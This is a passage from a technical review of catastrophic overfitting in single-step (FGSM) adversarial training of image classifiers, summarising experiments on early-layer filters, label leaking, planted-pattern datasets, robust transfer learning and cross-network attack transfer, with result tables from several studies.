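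The same reasoning explains why FGSM works early in training. Let r be a filter's response to a patch, divided by the length of the filter's weight vector. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that, for random weights, the probability that random noise within the budget ε outweighs this response is at most exp(−r²/(2ε²)). For ε = 0.04, this bound is practically zero when the response is 0.5 and 46% when it is 0.05. Random filters usually respond strongly compared with the noise, so few gates switch and the gradient stays almost constant. A ResNet-18 starts training with a gradient alignment of 0.85.

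Setting the filter to zero shows that it made the loss non-linear in this network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) recorded the outputs of the 64 first-layer filters in a collapsed ResNet-18 and removed the output that varied most. Accuracy on FGSM examples fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy rose from 75.9% to 76.3%. Removing the most variable output before the collapse had reduced FGSM accuracy by only 2.6 points.

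The collapsed network therefore needed the channel to resist FGSM but not to recognise ordinary images. Removing it left accuracy under PGD near zero. When He and colleagues continued training without the channel, robustness to PGD soon returned and lasted for some epochs before the network collapsed again. Removing one channel thus delays the failure, but other weights can take over the channel's role.

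### Distortion in the early layers

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start and a perturbation budget of 16/255. To find which layers catastrophic overfitting affected, they randomly changed the weights of one layer at a time before, during and after it occurred, and measured how much the loss changed.

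Before robustness collapsed, the loss was least sensitive to changes in the early layers. As robustness began to fall, those layers became sensitive first, and afterwards they were the most distorted, while the later layers changed much less. The largest singular values of the early filters, which measure how strongly a filter can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

These observations show where the change happens but not what causes it. To test the role of the early layers, Lin and colleagues deleted weights from layers 1 to 5 of the collapsed network. Deleting small weights had almost no effect. Deleting the largest 10% of weights lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22% and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. The same deletion in layers 14 to 17 had a smaller effect.

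Lin and colleagues conclude that the large early weights form a "pseudo-robust shortcut", which resists single-step attacks and lets the network avoid learning real robustness. The deletions support the first half of this claim, but an accuracy of 2.65% is a poor recovery, since a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 10%.

Changing the training method gives better evidence. Lin and colleagues perturbed the weights during training, most strongly in the early layers, so that the network could not depend on a few weights, and this prevented the collapse. Zhao and colleagues got a similar result by penalizing weights far from the average size in their layer. At 16/255, FGSM training with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding the penalty raised this to 15.7%, with no collapse in three runs. An ordinary penalty on the size of all weights did not prevent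 the collapse.

The location of the damage also matters for task transfer, since engineers who reuse a network often keep its early layers unchanged.

### Labels carried by the perturbation

He et al. tested what the collapsed network recognises in an FGSM example. They gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation from that label and checked whether the network then predicted it. A healthy network should predict the random label for fewer than 10% of the images, because the perturbation is meant to make that label less likely. A network that collapsed at a budget of 16/255 predicted it more than 90% of the time. For a network trained at 8/255, the highest rate was about 40%.

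In these cases, the perturbation overrides the image's content and determines the network's prediction. That supports the label-leaking explanation of Kurakin and colleagues over the idea that the attack has become weak, since a weak perturbation would leave the original prediction unchanged. The effect depends on the step size. For one image that He and colleagues examined, small steps along the perturbation made the network misclassify it, and only a step close to the full budget produced the label used to compute the perturbation. Kim and colleagues likewise found misclassified points between an image and its FGSM example.

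Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor. They argue that the perturbations of a collapsed network contain a trigger for each class, shared by all images of that class. To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a loss term that pushes each new perturbation away from its class average.

| FGSM training with a random start, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | Clean accuracy | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
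|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added term, final network | 80.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With the added term, final network | 73.3% | 21.0% | 14.8% |

The term also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100, on a second architecture and for a second single-step method. Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that class-specific triggers exist, but the evidence is weaker than that. Several other changes to the loss or the weights also prevent the collapse, and a change can work even if its rationale is wrong.

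Some of Zhao and colleagues' own measurements fit the idea poorly. If a trigger for each class dominated the perturbations, those of different classes should be easy to tell apart after the collapse. Instead, they overlapped completely, although they had formed separate groups in a healthy network. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation.

They therefore describe the collapse as a weak form of "unlearnable" data, meaning training images with added patterns that stop a network from learning their real content. If the two are related, a fix for one should also work for the other. This held for weak patterns with a budget of 4/255, where their penalty on unusual weights raised clean accuracy on such data from 17.5% to 86.7%. The analogy broke down at 8/255, where accuracy reached only 46.6% with the penalty, against 86.3% with adversarial training.

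The random-label test is the stronger evidence because it shows directly that the perturbation encodes a label, and it does not require all images of a class to share the same pattern.

### Changing the data to cause the collapse

The deletions show which weights a collapsed network needs, but not why training leads there. Ortiz-Jimenez et al. suspected the data and changed them to find out. They added a pattern to each image according to its label:

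x̃ = x + β · v(y)

Here v(y) is a striped or checked pattern of +1 and −1 values for class y, and β sets its strength. A network can classify the images by the patterns alone. An attacker with a budget ε can hide the pattern when ε is large compared with β, so the pattern's robustness depends on the ratio ε/β.

They trained an 18-layer network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 images altered in this way. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training on the original images does not collapse. The results on the altered images fell into three ranges:

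- When β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the patterns and was about as robust as on the original images.
- When β was much larger than ε, the network relied on the patterns and was highly robust.
- When β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

The collapse occurred when the pattern was helpful but not sufficient for a robust answer, so the network had to combine it with the real content of the image. Ortiz-Jimenez et al. propose that combining the two makes the loss more curved, and that this curvature breaks the FGSM attack.

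They tested this with a second version of the data, first removing everything in the original images that overlapped with the patterns so that the network had no need to combine the two sources. FGSM training did not collapse at any of the settings they had tried before, and the curvature stayed low for both FGSM and PGD training.

On the data that caused the collapse, the curvature rose steeply during the first epochs of both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD but kept growing under FGSM, ending at 100 times the value in the PGD-trained network. PGD's extra steps limit this growth because they let it find harmful perturbations even when the loss is curved.

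This experiment is the best evidence on causes from inspecting features, because with the same network and training method, whether training collapsed depended only on the images. The effect also appeared on four other datasets, with a larger network and under an ℓ2 limit. But the patterns are artificial, and natural images contain no perfectly reliable stripes. The claim that ordinary features play the same role rests partly on a similar rise in curvature when training collapses on unaltered CIFAR-10.

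Ortiz-Jimenez et al. made the opposite change, removing the fine detail (the high frequencies) from CIFAR-10 and training on what remained. Their results support the claim for natural images.

| Budget and images | PGD: robust | FGSM: robust | PGD: clean | FGSM: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, original | 50.6% | 0.0% | 80.9% | 85.6% |
| 8/255, without fine detail | 49.7% | 47.0% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
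| 16/255, original | 29.2% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 76.3% |
| 16/255, without fine detail | 28.4% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 78.6% |

At 8/255, removing fine detail prevented the collapse and left FGSM training 2.7 points behind PGD. This is consistent with the noise-sensitive Laplace filter, which responds to such detail. Removing it did not help at 16/255, so fine detail cannot be the only cause of the problem.

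Ortiz-Jimenez et al. disagree with He and colleagues in one respect. Ortiz-Jimenez et al. describe the perturbations after the collapse as pointing in meaningless directions, because they look like noise and no longer resemble the added patterns. The random-label test shows that a noisy perturbation can still carry label information that the network that produced it can use, even if the perturbation is meaningless with respect to the data.

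### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, examine the last layer, where each class score is a sum of contributions from the units in the last hidden layer. They attack the test images, average these contributions over the images of each class, and compute the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of classes. A high similarity means that the network uses the same units for both classes. For example, it might use a wheel-detecting unit for both cars and trucks.

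Their measure adds up the positive cosines. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so it can range from 0 to 90. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, it developed as follows, with robust accuracy in brackets:

| Checkpoint | Budget 8/255 | Budget 12/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Most robust | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
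| Last | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

The network first learned features shared between classes, then lost many of them while its robustness on test images slowly declined. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the training loss. A wheel detector, for example, raises the truck score on every image of a car, and once the loss is low, the network can reduce the loss further only by dropping such features. They prove for a simplified model that adversarial training drops shared features when the perturbation budget exceeds a threshold, even though these features always help robust classification.

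With FGSM training, the measure also rose until the most robust checkpoint. After the collapse, it dropped to 2.1, which is an average cosine of about 0.02 per pair. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features is a mechanism behind catastrophic overfitting.

The evidence for this is only correlational. At 8/255, the last PGD checkpoint was more robust than the epoch 10 checkpoint (42.5% against 36.9%) although its measure was much lower, so the measure does not track robustness closely. The value of 2.1 also comes from attacked images, almost all of which the collapsed network misclassifies. Their contributions may look unrelated because the attack succeeded, which would make the low value a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Forcing the network to keep its shared features during FGSM training would help to decide between these explanations.

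### FGSM networks before the collapse

The data of Ortiz-Jimenez et al. can also be used to compare healthy FGSM networks directly with PGD networks, because the planted patterns show which information a network uses. They trained networks at a budget of 6/255 on images with patterns of strength 8/255, then tested them on images with the right pattern for each class, with no pattern, and with the pattern of a different class.

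A network trained without attacks classified images with the right pattern almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on images without a pattern, so it had learned only the patterns. The PGD-trained network did best with the right pattern, worse with none and worst with the wrong one, but it did better than guessing in all three cases, so it had learned to use both the patterns and the real content. The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until it collapsed around epoch 8, and then like the network trained without attacks.

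They also checked how much information about the real content the last hidden layer contained, whether or not the network used it. To do this, they fitted a linear classifier to the layer's outputs and tested it on the original CIFAR-10 task. Its accuracy rose at a similar rate for FGSM and PGD training at first. After the collapse, it fell for FGSM but kept rising for PGD.

In this experiment, the features differed when the network collapsed, and single-step training alone did not produce the difference. But the experiment covers only the first few epochs, and a network that has not yet collapsed may already be moving toward collapse. Matching accuracy on three sets of test images also does not prove that two networks use the same filters or respond to the same parts of an object.

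Zhao and colleagues compared the predictions and perturbations produced under FGSM and PGD training. The predictions for different classes were about equally similar under both methods. Within a class, FGSM perturbations resembled one another less than PGD perturbations did, yet the network's predictions on the perturbed images were much more uniform. Zhao and colleagues conclude that FGSM's single step restricts the directions of the attack and so causes the collapse. But FGSM training without their added terms collapsed in their experiments, so the uniform predictions could equally be a symptom of the collapse. Repeating the measurements on FGSM networks that do not collapse, such as those trained with GradAlign, would separate the two explanations.

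## Experiments that reuse a trained network on a new task

Before it collapses, an FGSM-trained network seems to use much the same information in an image as a PGD-trained one. If so, the two should be about equally useful as starting points for a new task. Reusing a network takes two rounds of training, first on the source task and then on the target task, and each round can use clean images, FGSM examples or PGD examples. The attack in the first round shapes the features carried over to the new task, and the attack in the second determines how the network uses them.

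### What freezing layers preserves

Freezing the early layers also fixes how far an attack can move the features those layers compute. The retrained layers determine how heavily the output depends on each feature.

Suppose the frozen layers compute two features, both equal to 0.5 for an image, and an attack can lower one by 0.1 and the other by 0.8. The new last layer computes a weighted sum of the features and classifies the image correctly if the sum is above zero. With weights of 1 and 2, the clean sum is 1.5, but an attack can lower it by 1.7 and change the label. With weights of 1 and 0, the clean sum is 0.5, and an attack can lower it by 0.1. Clean retraining leads toward the first weights because the larger clean sum gives a lower loss, while adversarial retraining leads toward the second because the label stays correct under attack. If an attack could move both features by 0.8, neither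 kind of retraining could protect this image.

*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) identifies these early layers, the feature extractor, as a source of robustness in adversarially trained networks, and reuses them to transfer robustness to new tasks without adversarial training on those tasks. The resulting networks can have lower clean accuracy than networks transferred from an ordinarily trained source. To address this, the paper retrains all the layers with an extra loss term that keeps the features close to those of the robust source.

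### From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10

Davchev and colleagues trained three 56-layer networks on CIFAR-100, one on clean images, one with FGSM and one with PGD, and reused them on CIFAR-10. In the adversarial training, the clean and perturbed halves of each batch counted equally in the loss. The perturbation budget was 0.0625 on pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, which equals the usual 8 levels out of 256. To avoid label leaking, they computed FGSM examples from the label the network predicted instead of the true one.

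The experiments retrained only the last layer, the last block of 18 layers, or all 56 layers. When all 56 were retrained, the source network supplied just the starting weights. The black-box attacks used adversarial examples computed on a DenseNet-121, a different architecture, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after retraining on clean images.

| Layers retrained | Source training | Clean images | Black-box FGSM | White-box FGSM | White-box PGD |
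|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 73.1% | 33.5% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | FGSM | 69.0% | 46.3% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 | PGD | 64.9% | 62.6% | 18.0% | 12.0% |
| 18 | Ordinary | 91.2% | 41.1% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| 18 | FGSM | 89.1% | 58.3% | 43.3% | 2.4% |
| 18 | PGD | 84.6% | 80.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| 56 | Ordinary | 92.6% | 35.0% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| 56 | FGSM | 91.9% | 37.9% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| 56 | PGD | 91.4% | 42.4% | 19.9% | 0.0% |

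With 18 layers retrained, the network from the PGD source was 22 points more accurate under black-box FGSM than the one from the FGSM source. It almost matched a network trained with PGD directly on CIFAR-10, which scored 81.1%. Under white-box PGD, its accuracy was 12.5%, about a third of the 36.1% from direct PGD training. Retraining all the layers on clean images erased the white-box robustness of both transferred networks.

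The robustness results in the rows with frozen layers support Davchev and colleagues' claim that PGD features transfer more easily. The clean accuracy results are evidence against it, because the PGD source gave the least accurate network at every depth of retraining. With only the last layer retrained, that network's clean accuracy was 8 points lower than with the ordinary source and 4 points lower than with the FGSM source.

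### A source that may already have failed

The table omits the robustness of the three source networks on CIFAR-100 because Davchev and colleagues do not report it. The closest substitute is the network they trained with FGSM directly on CIFAR-10, which correctly classified 78.6% of white-box FGSM examples but only 13.5% of white-box PGD examples. A gap that wide is typical of catastrophic overfitting, which seems to have partly occurred here. The gap was wider in a second network, for which they used the true label to compute FGSM examples. Its accuracy was 88.5% on FGSM examples, 87.4% on clean images and 0.2% on PGD examples.

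If the FGSM source on CIFAR-100 had failed in the same way, it had little robustness to pass on, and the comparison is not evidence about healthy single-step training. Davchev and colleagues write that both methods transferred the same proportion of their white-box robustness. This holds under white-box FGSM when 18 layers are retrained and robustness is measured against networks trained directly on CIFAR-10. The FGSM source then kept 55% and the PGD source 58%. Under white-box PGD, however, the shares were 18% and 35%. The shares should be measured against the robustness of the source networks, but those figures are missing.

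The runs with adversarial retraining leave a second gap. The table shows accuracy under white-box PGD when all 56 layers were open to retraining.

| Starting weights | Clean retraining | FGSM retraining | PGD retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0% | 13.5% | 36.1% |
| Ordinary CIFAR-100 network | 0.0% | 1.8% | 39.2% |
| FGSM CIFAR-100 network | 0.0% | 1.5% | not run |
| PGD CIFAR-100 network | 0.0% | not run | 41.3% |

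The robust source accounts for only 2.1 points of the study's headline gain of 5.2 points, as the last two rows show. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of such a difference is about 0.7 points, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it, but randomness in training might.

Retraining an FGSM source with PGD would show whether the source attack matters. If the network reached 41%, the FGSM features would be as good a starting point as the PGD ones, and if it stayed near 39%, they would be no better than ordinary features. Davchev and colleagues instead retrained the FGSM source with FGSM. Both networks that started from CIFAR-100 weights and were retrained with FGSM ended below 2%, with 72% to 78% accuracy on FGSM examples. They overfit catastrophically during retraining, so these runs can't be used to judge the source.

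Robust source features made a far larger difference when part of the network stayed frozen. When PGD training updated only the last 18 layers, the PGD source reached 39.1% accuracy under white-box PGD and 81.3% on clean inputs, compared with 1.0% and 60.8% for the ordinary source. Even with more than half of its layers frozen, the PGD source was 3 points more accurate under attack than a network trained with PGD from random weights, though it was 2.6 points less accurate on clean inputs. When PGD training updated only the last layer, accuracy under attack was 20.3% from the PGD source and 0.0% from the ordinary one. This is what one would expect if an attack can move every ordinary feature too far for any last-layer weights to compensate.

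### Changing only the retraining attack

The other run missing from the grid would retrain a robust source with FGSM. Zhao and Bagchi (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* They started from Swin-B and ViT-B/16, two public image transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) already robustly trained on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. They then adapted each one to five smaller datasets, using either plain FGSM, with no random start, or PGD-7 with steps of ε/4.

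For each dataset they compared four ways of retraining. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and linear probing trains only the last layer. BitFit updates the last layer and the biases, which are the constants added inside each layer. Adapter trains the last layer and small new layers inserted into the network.

Averaged over all datasets and retraining methods, Swin networks trained with FGSM were less robust against PGD-10 than those trained with PGD, by 0.39 points at a budget of 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. Their clean accuracy was higher, by 0.35 points at 4/255 and 1.21 points at 8/255. On ViT at 8/255, FGSM was 1.85 points less robust than PGD. Zhao and Bagchi also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images from each of two datasets and found an average gap between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

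PGD retraining gave slightly but consistently higher accuracy under PGD-10 than FGSM retraining did. It was higher in all 40 pairs of runs at 8/255 and in 16 of 20 at 4/255. None of these networks collapsed, so catastrophic overfitting does not explain the advantage of the extra steps. FGSM retraining gave higher clean accuracy in most pairs, as is usual when training uses milder perturbations.

FGSM took a quarter as long as PGD-7, which is the usual saving. Freezing layers does not shorten PGD training much. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning of the Swin network took 2.3 hours on clean images and 13.5 hours with PGD. Linear probing took 0.7 hours on clean images but 12 hours with PGD, because every attack step has to run through the whole network even if training updates only its last layer.

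Zhao and Bagchi then raised the budget on Caltech256 until one of the methods failed. The table gives the Swin network's accuracy under PGD-10 at the training budget.

| Budget (of 255) | All layers, PGD | All layers, FGSM | Last layer, PGD | Last layer, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.2% | 72.6% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 4 | 64.5% | 63.6% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| 8 | 50.4% | 50.1% | 53.4% | 52.3% |
| 16 | 34.5% | 24.5% | 31.1% | 27.2% |
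| 24 | 2.9% | 9.1% | 17.8% | 11.9% |
| 32 | – | – | 10.9% | 5.0% |

With all layers trained, FGSM began to collapse at a budget of 12/255, and neither attack produced a useful network at 24/255. When only the last layer was trained, FGSM never collapsed, even at 32/255, but at that budget its network was less than half as robust as PGD's. Zhao and Bagchi attribute this gap to FGSM being a weaker attack, since its perturbations grew less similar to PGD's as the budget grew.

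They suggest that training fewer weights keeps the network away from the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the damage in collapsed networks began in the early layers, which linear probing does not train. Linear probing can change how the output combines the features but not how the features respond to noise, so it can do little to make the attack's gradient misleading.

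Catastrophic overfitting did not occur, so methods that prevent it did not improve robustness. At 8/255 on Caltech256, plain FGSM and FGSM with the GradAlign penalty both averaged 53.7% accuracy under PGD-10, and FGSM with a random start averaged 53.3%. GradAlign took 51% longer. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of fine-tuning, argues more generally that training dynamics seen when starting from random weights may not carry over to pretrained weights.

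Two features of the design may make FGSM look somewhat safer than it is. Zhao and Bagchi report each network at the epoch with its best PGD-10 accuracy on the test images, which hides any later collapse. At 12/255 the full fine-tuning run collapsed, yet its best epoch was only 3.2 points behind PGD. Training a transformer from scratch would have taken too much compute, so they illustrate the danger of training from scratch with a ResNet-50, whose accuracy ended near zero under PGD. That comparison changes the architecture as well as the starting weights.

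Davchev and colleagues vary the attack used to train the source network, which bears on whether FGSM and PGD learn different features. Zhao and Bagchi keep the source fixed and vary the attack used to adapt it, which bears on whether an attack that takes little compute can preserve existing robustness. They do not state which attack trained their ImageNet networks, so their results cannot show whether single-step source training would have done as well. Their results also do not contradict the failed FGSM retraining of 2019, which started from an ordinary source or from one that had probably collapsed.

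### How much the starting weights matter

In one of Zhao and Bagchi's experiments, the starting weights mattered much more than the number of attack steps. They used a published method that adversarially trains only the last layer, then fine-tunes the whole network. On a dataset of dog breeds, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, this raised accuracy under PGD-10 from about 40% to about 65%, whichever attacks they trained with.

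| Attack for the last layer | Attack for the whole network | PGD-10, budget 4/255 | PGD-10, budget 8/255 | Time at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | PGD | 64.6% | 36.6% | 749 min |
| PGD | FGSM | 64.6% | 35.5% | 465 min |
| FGSM | PGD | 65.7% | 37.4% | 466 min |
| FGSM | FGSM | 64.6% | 35.3% | 182 min |

FGSM worked at least as well as PGD in the opening stage, but switching to PGD in the closing stage improved results by one or two points at 8/255. A randomly initialized last layer probably damages the robust features by sending large, arbitrary updates back into them before it has learned the new classes, and a single attack step is enough to avoid that.

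Starting from an ordinary network is riskier. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning of these networks often transfers poorly, even at small budgets, and sometimes ends close to random guessing. With adversarial fine-tuning, the network adapts to the new task only late in training, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it adapts at once. Changing the perturbation budget on a schedule during training prevented the problem. In the CIFAR experiment of Davchev and colleagues, the ordinary source network did not have this problem when PGD retrained every layer, but it failed badly when PGD retrained only 18 layers.

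Davchev and colleagues say their gain from robust starting weights is in line with *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), where a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial pre-training kept 57.4% accuracy under PGD. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts on a sample of 1,000 images, and accuracy fell to 52.9%. That was still 7.1 points above the network without pre-training, which was tested with a weaker attack. Restarts removed 4.5 points, while extra steps alone had removed 0.2. The gain Davchev and colleagues report is about as large as the drop from restarts, and they tested with the weaker kind of attack.

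The bachelor's thesis *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Wünsch, 2026) reverses their direction of transfer. Wünsch trained networks with PGD-7 on CIFAR-10 and reused them on CIFAR-100, unfreezing one more block of layers at a time. For each correctly classified image, he found the smallest perturbation with which PGD could change the prediction, and he reported the median as the measure of robustness. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. The results below are for a wide 34-layer ResNet.

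| Blocks retrained | Clean retraining: accuracy | Clean retraining: median perturbation | PGD retraining: accuracy | PGD retraining: median perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 0.028 | 45.3% | 0.022 |
| 2 | 17.3% | 0.018 | 47.8% | 0.022 |
| 3 | 39.0% | 0.012 | 46.2% | 0.022 |
| 4 | 50.9% | 0.007 | 42.7% | 0.023 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.002 | 41.6% | 0.022 |

With clean retraining, each additional block raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. The high median in the top row is misleading because it covers only the tenth of the images that the network classified correctly. Features that separate ten classes also seem to work poorly for separating a hundred. In the easier direction, from 100 classes to 10, Davchev and colleagues reached 64.9% by retraining only the last layer.

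With PGD retraining, the median hardly depended on the number of retrained blocks, and it exceeded the 0.018 of a network trained with PGD on CIFAR-100 from the start. This may not be due to reuse, because retraining all five blocks, which Wünsch notes amounts to training from scratch, also reached 0.022. Clean accuracy in that run was 41.6%, compared with 52.8% for the network trained from the start. The retraining run lasted 30 epochs and the other 200, so the shorter schedule alone could explain the higher median. The shorter schedule also accounts for most of the tenfold saving in training time.

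### Clean accuracy after transfer

Robust networks are usually less accurate on the task they were trained for. *VanillaBench* reports that they classify between 50% and 84% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 93.6% for its ordinary reference network. This lower accuracy might suggest that robust networks' features are also less useful for other tasks.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues found the opposite in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They trained ImageNet networks at many budgets, using PGD with three steps, and measured clean accuracy on 12 other datasets. When they retrained only the last layer, the best robust network beat the best ordinary one on all 12, though by less than 0.3 points on three. The largest gains were on CIFAR-10, from 81.3% to 95.5%, and CIFAR-100, from 60.1% to 81.2%. When they retrained every layer, these gains shrank to 1 point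 and 3 points, and the gains on several other datasets disappeared.

The best budget varied by dataset. Most of these networks had ℓ2 budgets, and the best were 3 and 1 for the CIFAR datasets and about ten times smaller for most of the others. Salman and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how fine the useful detail in the images is. CIFAR images are small, and enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads each original pixel over several new ones, so a network that ignores fine detail loses little. When they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the results on the other datasets resembled those on CIFAR.

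They also trained ResNet-50s under the ℓ∞ limit that FGSM and PGD studies normally use. The table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet and, after training a new last layer, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Source budget (of 255) | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 75.8% | 78.2% | 55.6% |
| 0.5 | 73.7% | 90.6% | 72.9% |
| 1 | 72.1% | 91.5% | 74.2% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 92.7% | 76.2% |
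| 4 | 63.9% | 93.4% | 77.2% |
| 8 | 54.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |

A budget of 0.5/255 already gave four fifths of the gain on CIFAR-10. The loss is close to linear over such small perturbations, so one attack step should find nearly the same perturbation as three. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that FGSM training on ImageNet was stable up to 4/255. Single-step training should therefore provide most of this benefit, although Salman and colleagues did not try it.

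Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) and showed that the advantage depends on how much data the new task offers. They retrained the last three blocks of ImageNet ResNet-50s on images of house numbers. With 100 training images, the ordinarily trained network reached 23.5% accuracy and an adversarially trained one reached 37.9%. With 3,200 images, they reached 74.3% and 85.6%, and with the full dataset of 73,257 images, 95.3% and 96.0%. A network trained from random weights on the full dataset did better than both, reaching 96.5%.

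A robust source can transfer worse than an ordinary one if its perturbation budget is too large. In the same study, when the whole CIFAR-100 training set was available, the source with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 reached 76.1%, compared with 78.5% for the ordinary source and 79.5% for the source with a budget of 4/255.

*Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) tested publicly released robust ResNet-50s and found that the more robust ones did worse on clean data in its downstream tasks, though the drop was smaller than on ImageNet itself. Robust networks also did not help when the images for the new task were corrupted. Whether robust training helps or hurts transfer seems to depend on the tasks and the perturbation budget. Salman and colleagues picked the best budget for each dataset, which favours the robust networks.

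These results help explain why Davchev and colleagues' PGD-trained source network lost clean accuracy. They trained it on small images at a budget of 8/255 and transferred it to images of the same size. Because the new images were not enlarged, their fine detail stayed at a scale that PGD training had taught the network to ignore. The source data were also far less varied than ImageNet.

### Source networks trained with one attack step

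The study by Utrera and colleagues comes closest to the missing comparison. Besides their PGD-20 source network, they trained an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a single attack step, using an ℓ2 budget of 3 for both. The step started at the image and followed the gradient for a length of 6. They clipped it to 3, so the perturbation always ended on the edge of the budget, as in FGSM. They also trained a network on images with random noise of the same maximum size.

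After retraining on the six target datasets, both adversarially trained source networks did better than the ordinary one. The PGD-20 network did slightly better than the single-step network on all six, and both did better than the network trained on random noise. Utrera and colleagues describe the benefit of more steps as marginal. For clean accuracy, then, using the gradient to choose the perturbation mattered more than refining it over 20 steps.

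The comparison has weaknesses. Utrera and colleagues downloaded the PGD-20 network from a public repository but trained the single-step network themselves, so the two may differ in more than the number of steps. The single-step network was also more accurate on ImageNet, at 60.3% against 57.9%, which could mean it was less robust. Utrera and colleagues did not measure the robustness of either network before or after transfer.

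Catastrophic overfitting is unlikely to explain the small gap, because it seldom occurs under an ℓ2 limit. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compared one-step and seven-step training under this limit and tested the networks with PGD-20 from ten random starts. The one-step networks were more robust at small test budgets and the seven-step networks at large ones, and both were far more robust than an ordinary network. The single-step source network of Utrera and colleagues was therefore probably robust, unlike the FGSM networks of Davchev and colleagues.

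No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison. Recent work varies the retraining attack, the architecture or the number of frozen layers, but assumes a robust source. An ℓ∞ version could use networks that are already public. Wong and colleagues published the weights of an ImageNet classifier trained with FGSM and a random start at 2/255, which kept 43% accuracy under PGD, and Salman and colleagues published networks trained with three steps at the same budget. Fitting a new last layer to each network, and then retraining each with PGD, would show whether the source attack matters when neither source has collapsed. The difference should be small at 2/255. A budget of 8/255 would be a harder test because a single step is a less accurate attack there, and the FGSM-trained source would first have to remain accurate under a multi-step attack on its own task.

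## Experiments that attack one network with examples made on another

If a perturbation computed on one network also fools a second, the two networks probably respond to some of the same patterns. Attack transfer can therefore test whether networks trained with FGSM and PGD learn similar features. Each kind of network has to be tested as both the source and the target of attacks, because examples made on a network that is hard to fool may still work well against others.

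### Nine pairings on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained separate versions of their wide CIFAR-10 network on clean images, with FGSM and with PGD. They made PGD-7 examples at a budget of 8/255 on one network and tested them on another that had started from different random weights. The table gives the accuracy of the attacked network. The last column gives its accuracy when the examples were made on that network itself.

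| Victim's training | Clean images | Clean-trained surrogate | FGSM-trained surrogate | PGD-trained surrogate | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 79.7% | 4.1% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 64.2% | 50.0% |

The PGD-trained network's resistance to transferred examples depends heavily on how the surrogate was trained. It loses about one point of accuracy to examples made on clean-trained or FGSM-trained surrogates, but 23 points to examples made on a PGD-trained copy, which is 62% of the 37 points it loses in the white-box attack. Davchev and colleagues made their black-box examples on a clean-trained network, so their high black-box scores for PGD training come from a test that favors it.

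The most surprising entry is the 0.0% accuracy of one FGSM-trained network on examples made on the other. The two networks had different starting weights, yet nearly every perturbation that PGD found on one also fooled the other. Flaws peculiar to one set of weights, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, would not transfer this way. The weaknesses must come from something the two networks share, such as the architecture, the images or the training method. The FGSM-trained network still correctly classifies 56.5% and 71.6% of the examples made on the other two surrogates, so it is not fragile in every direction.

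Sharing weaknesses with a copy is not unique to FGSM training, since the clean-trained pair also scores 0.0%. Oddly, the clean-trained network does slightly better against examples made on itself than against examples made on its copy, although an attack made on the victim itself should be at least as effective. FGSM training seems to have replaced some of the usual weaknesses with others that FGSM-trained networks share.

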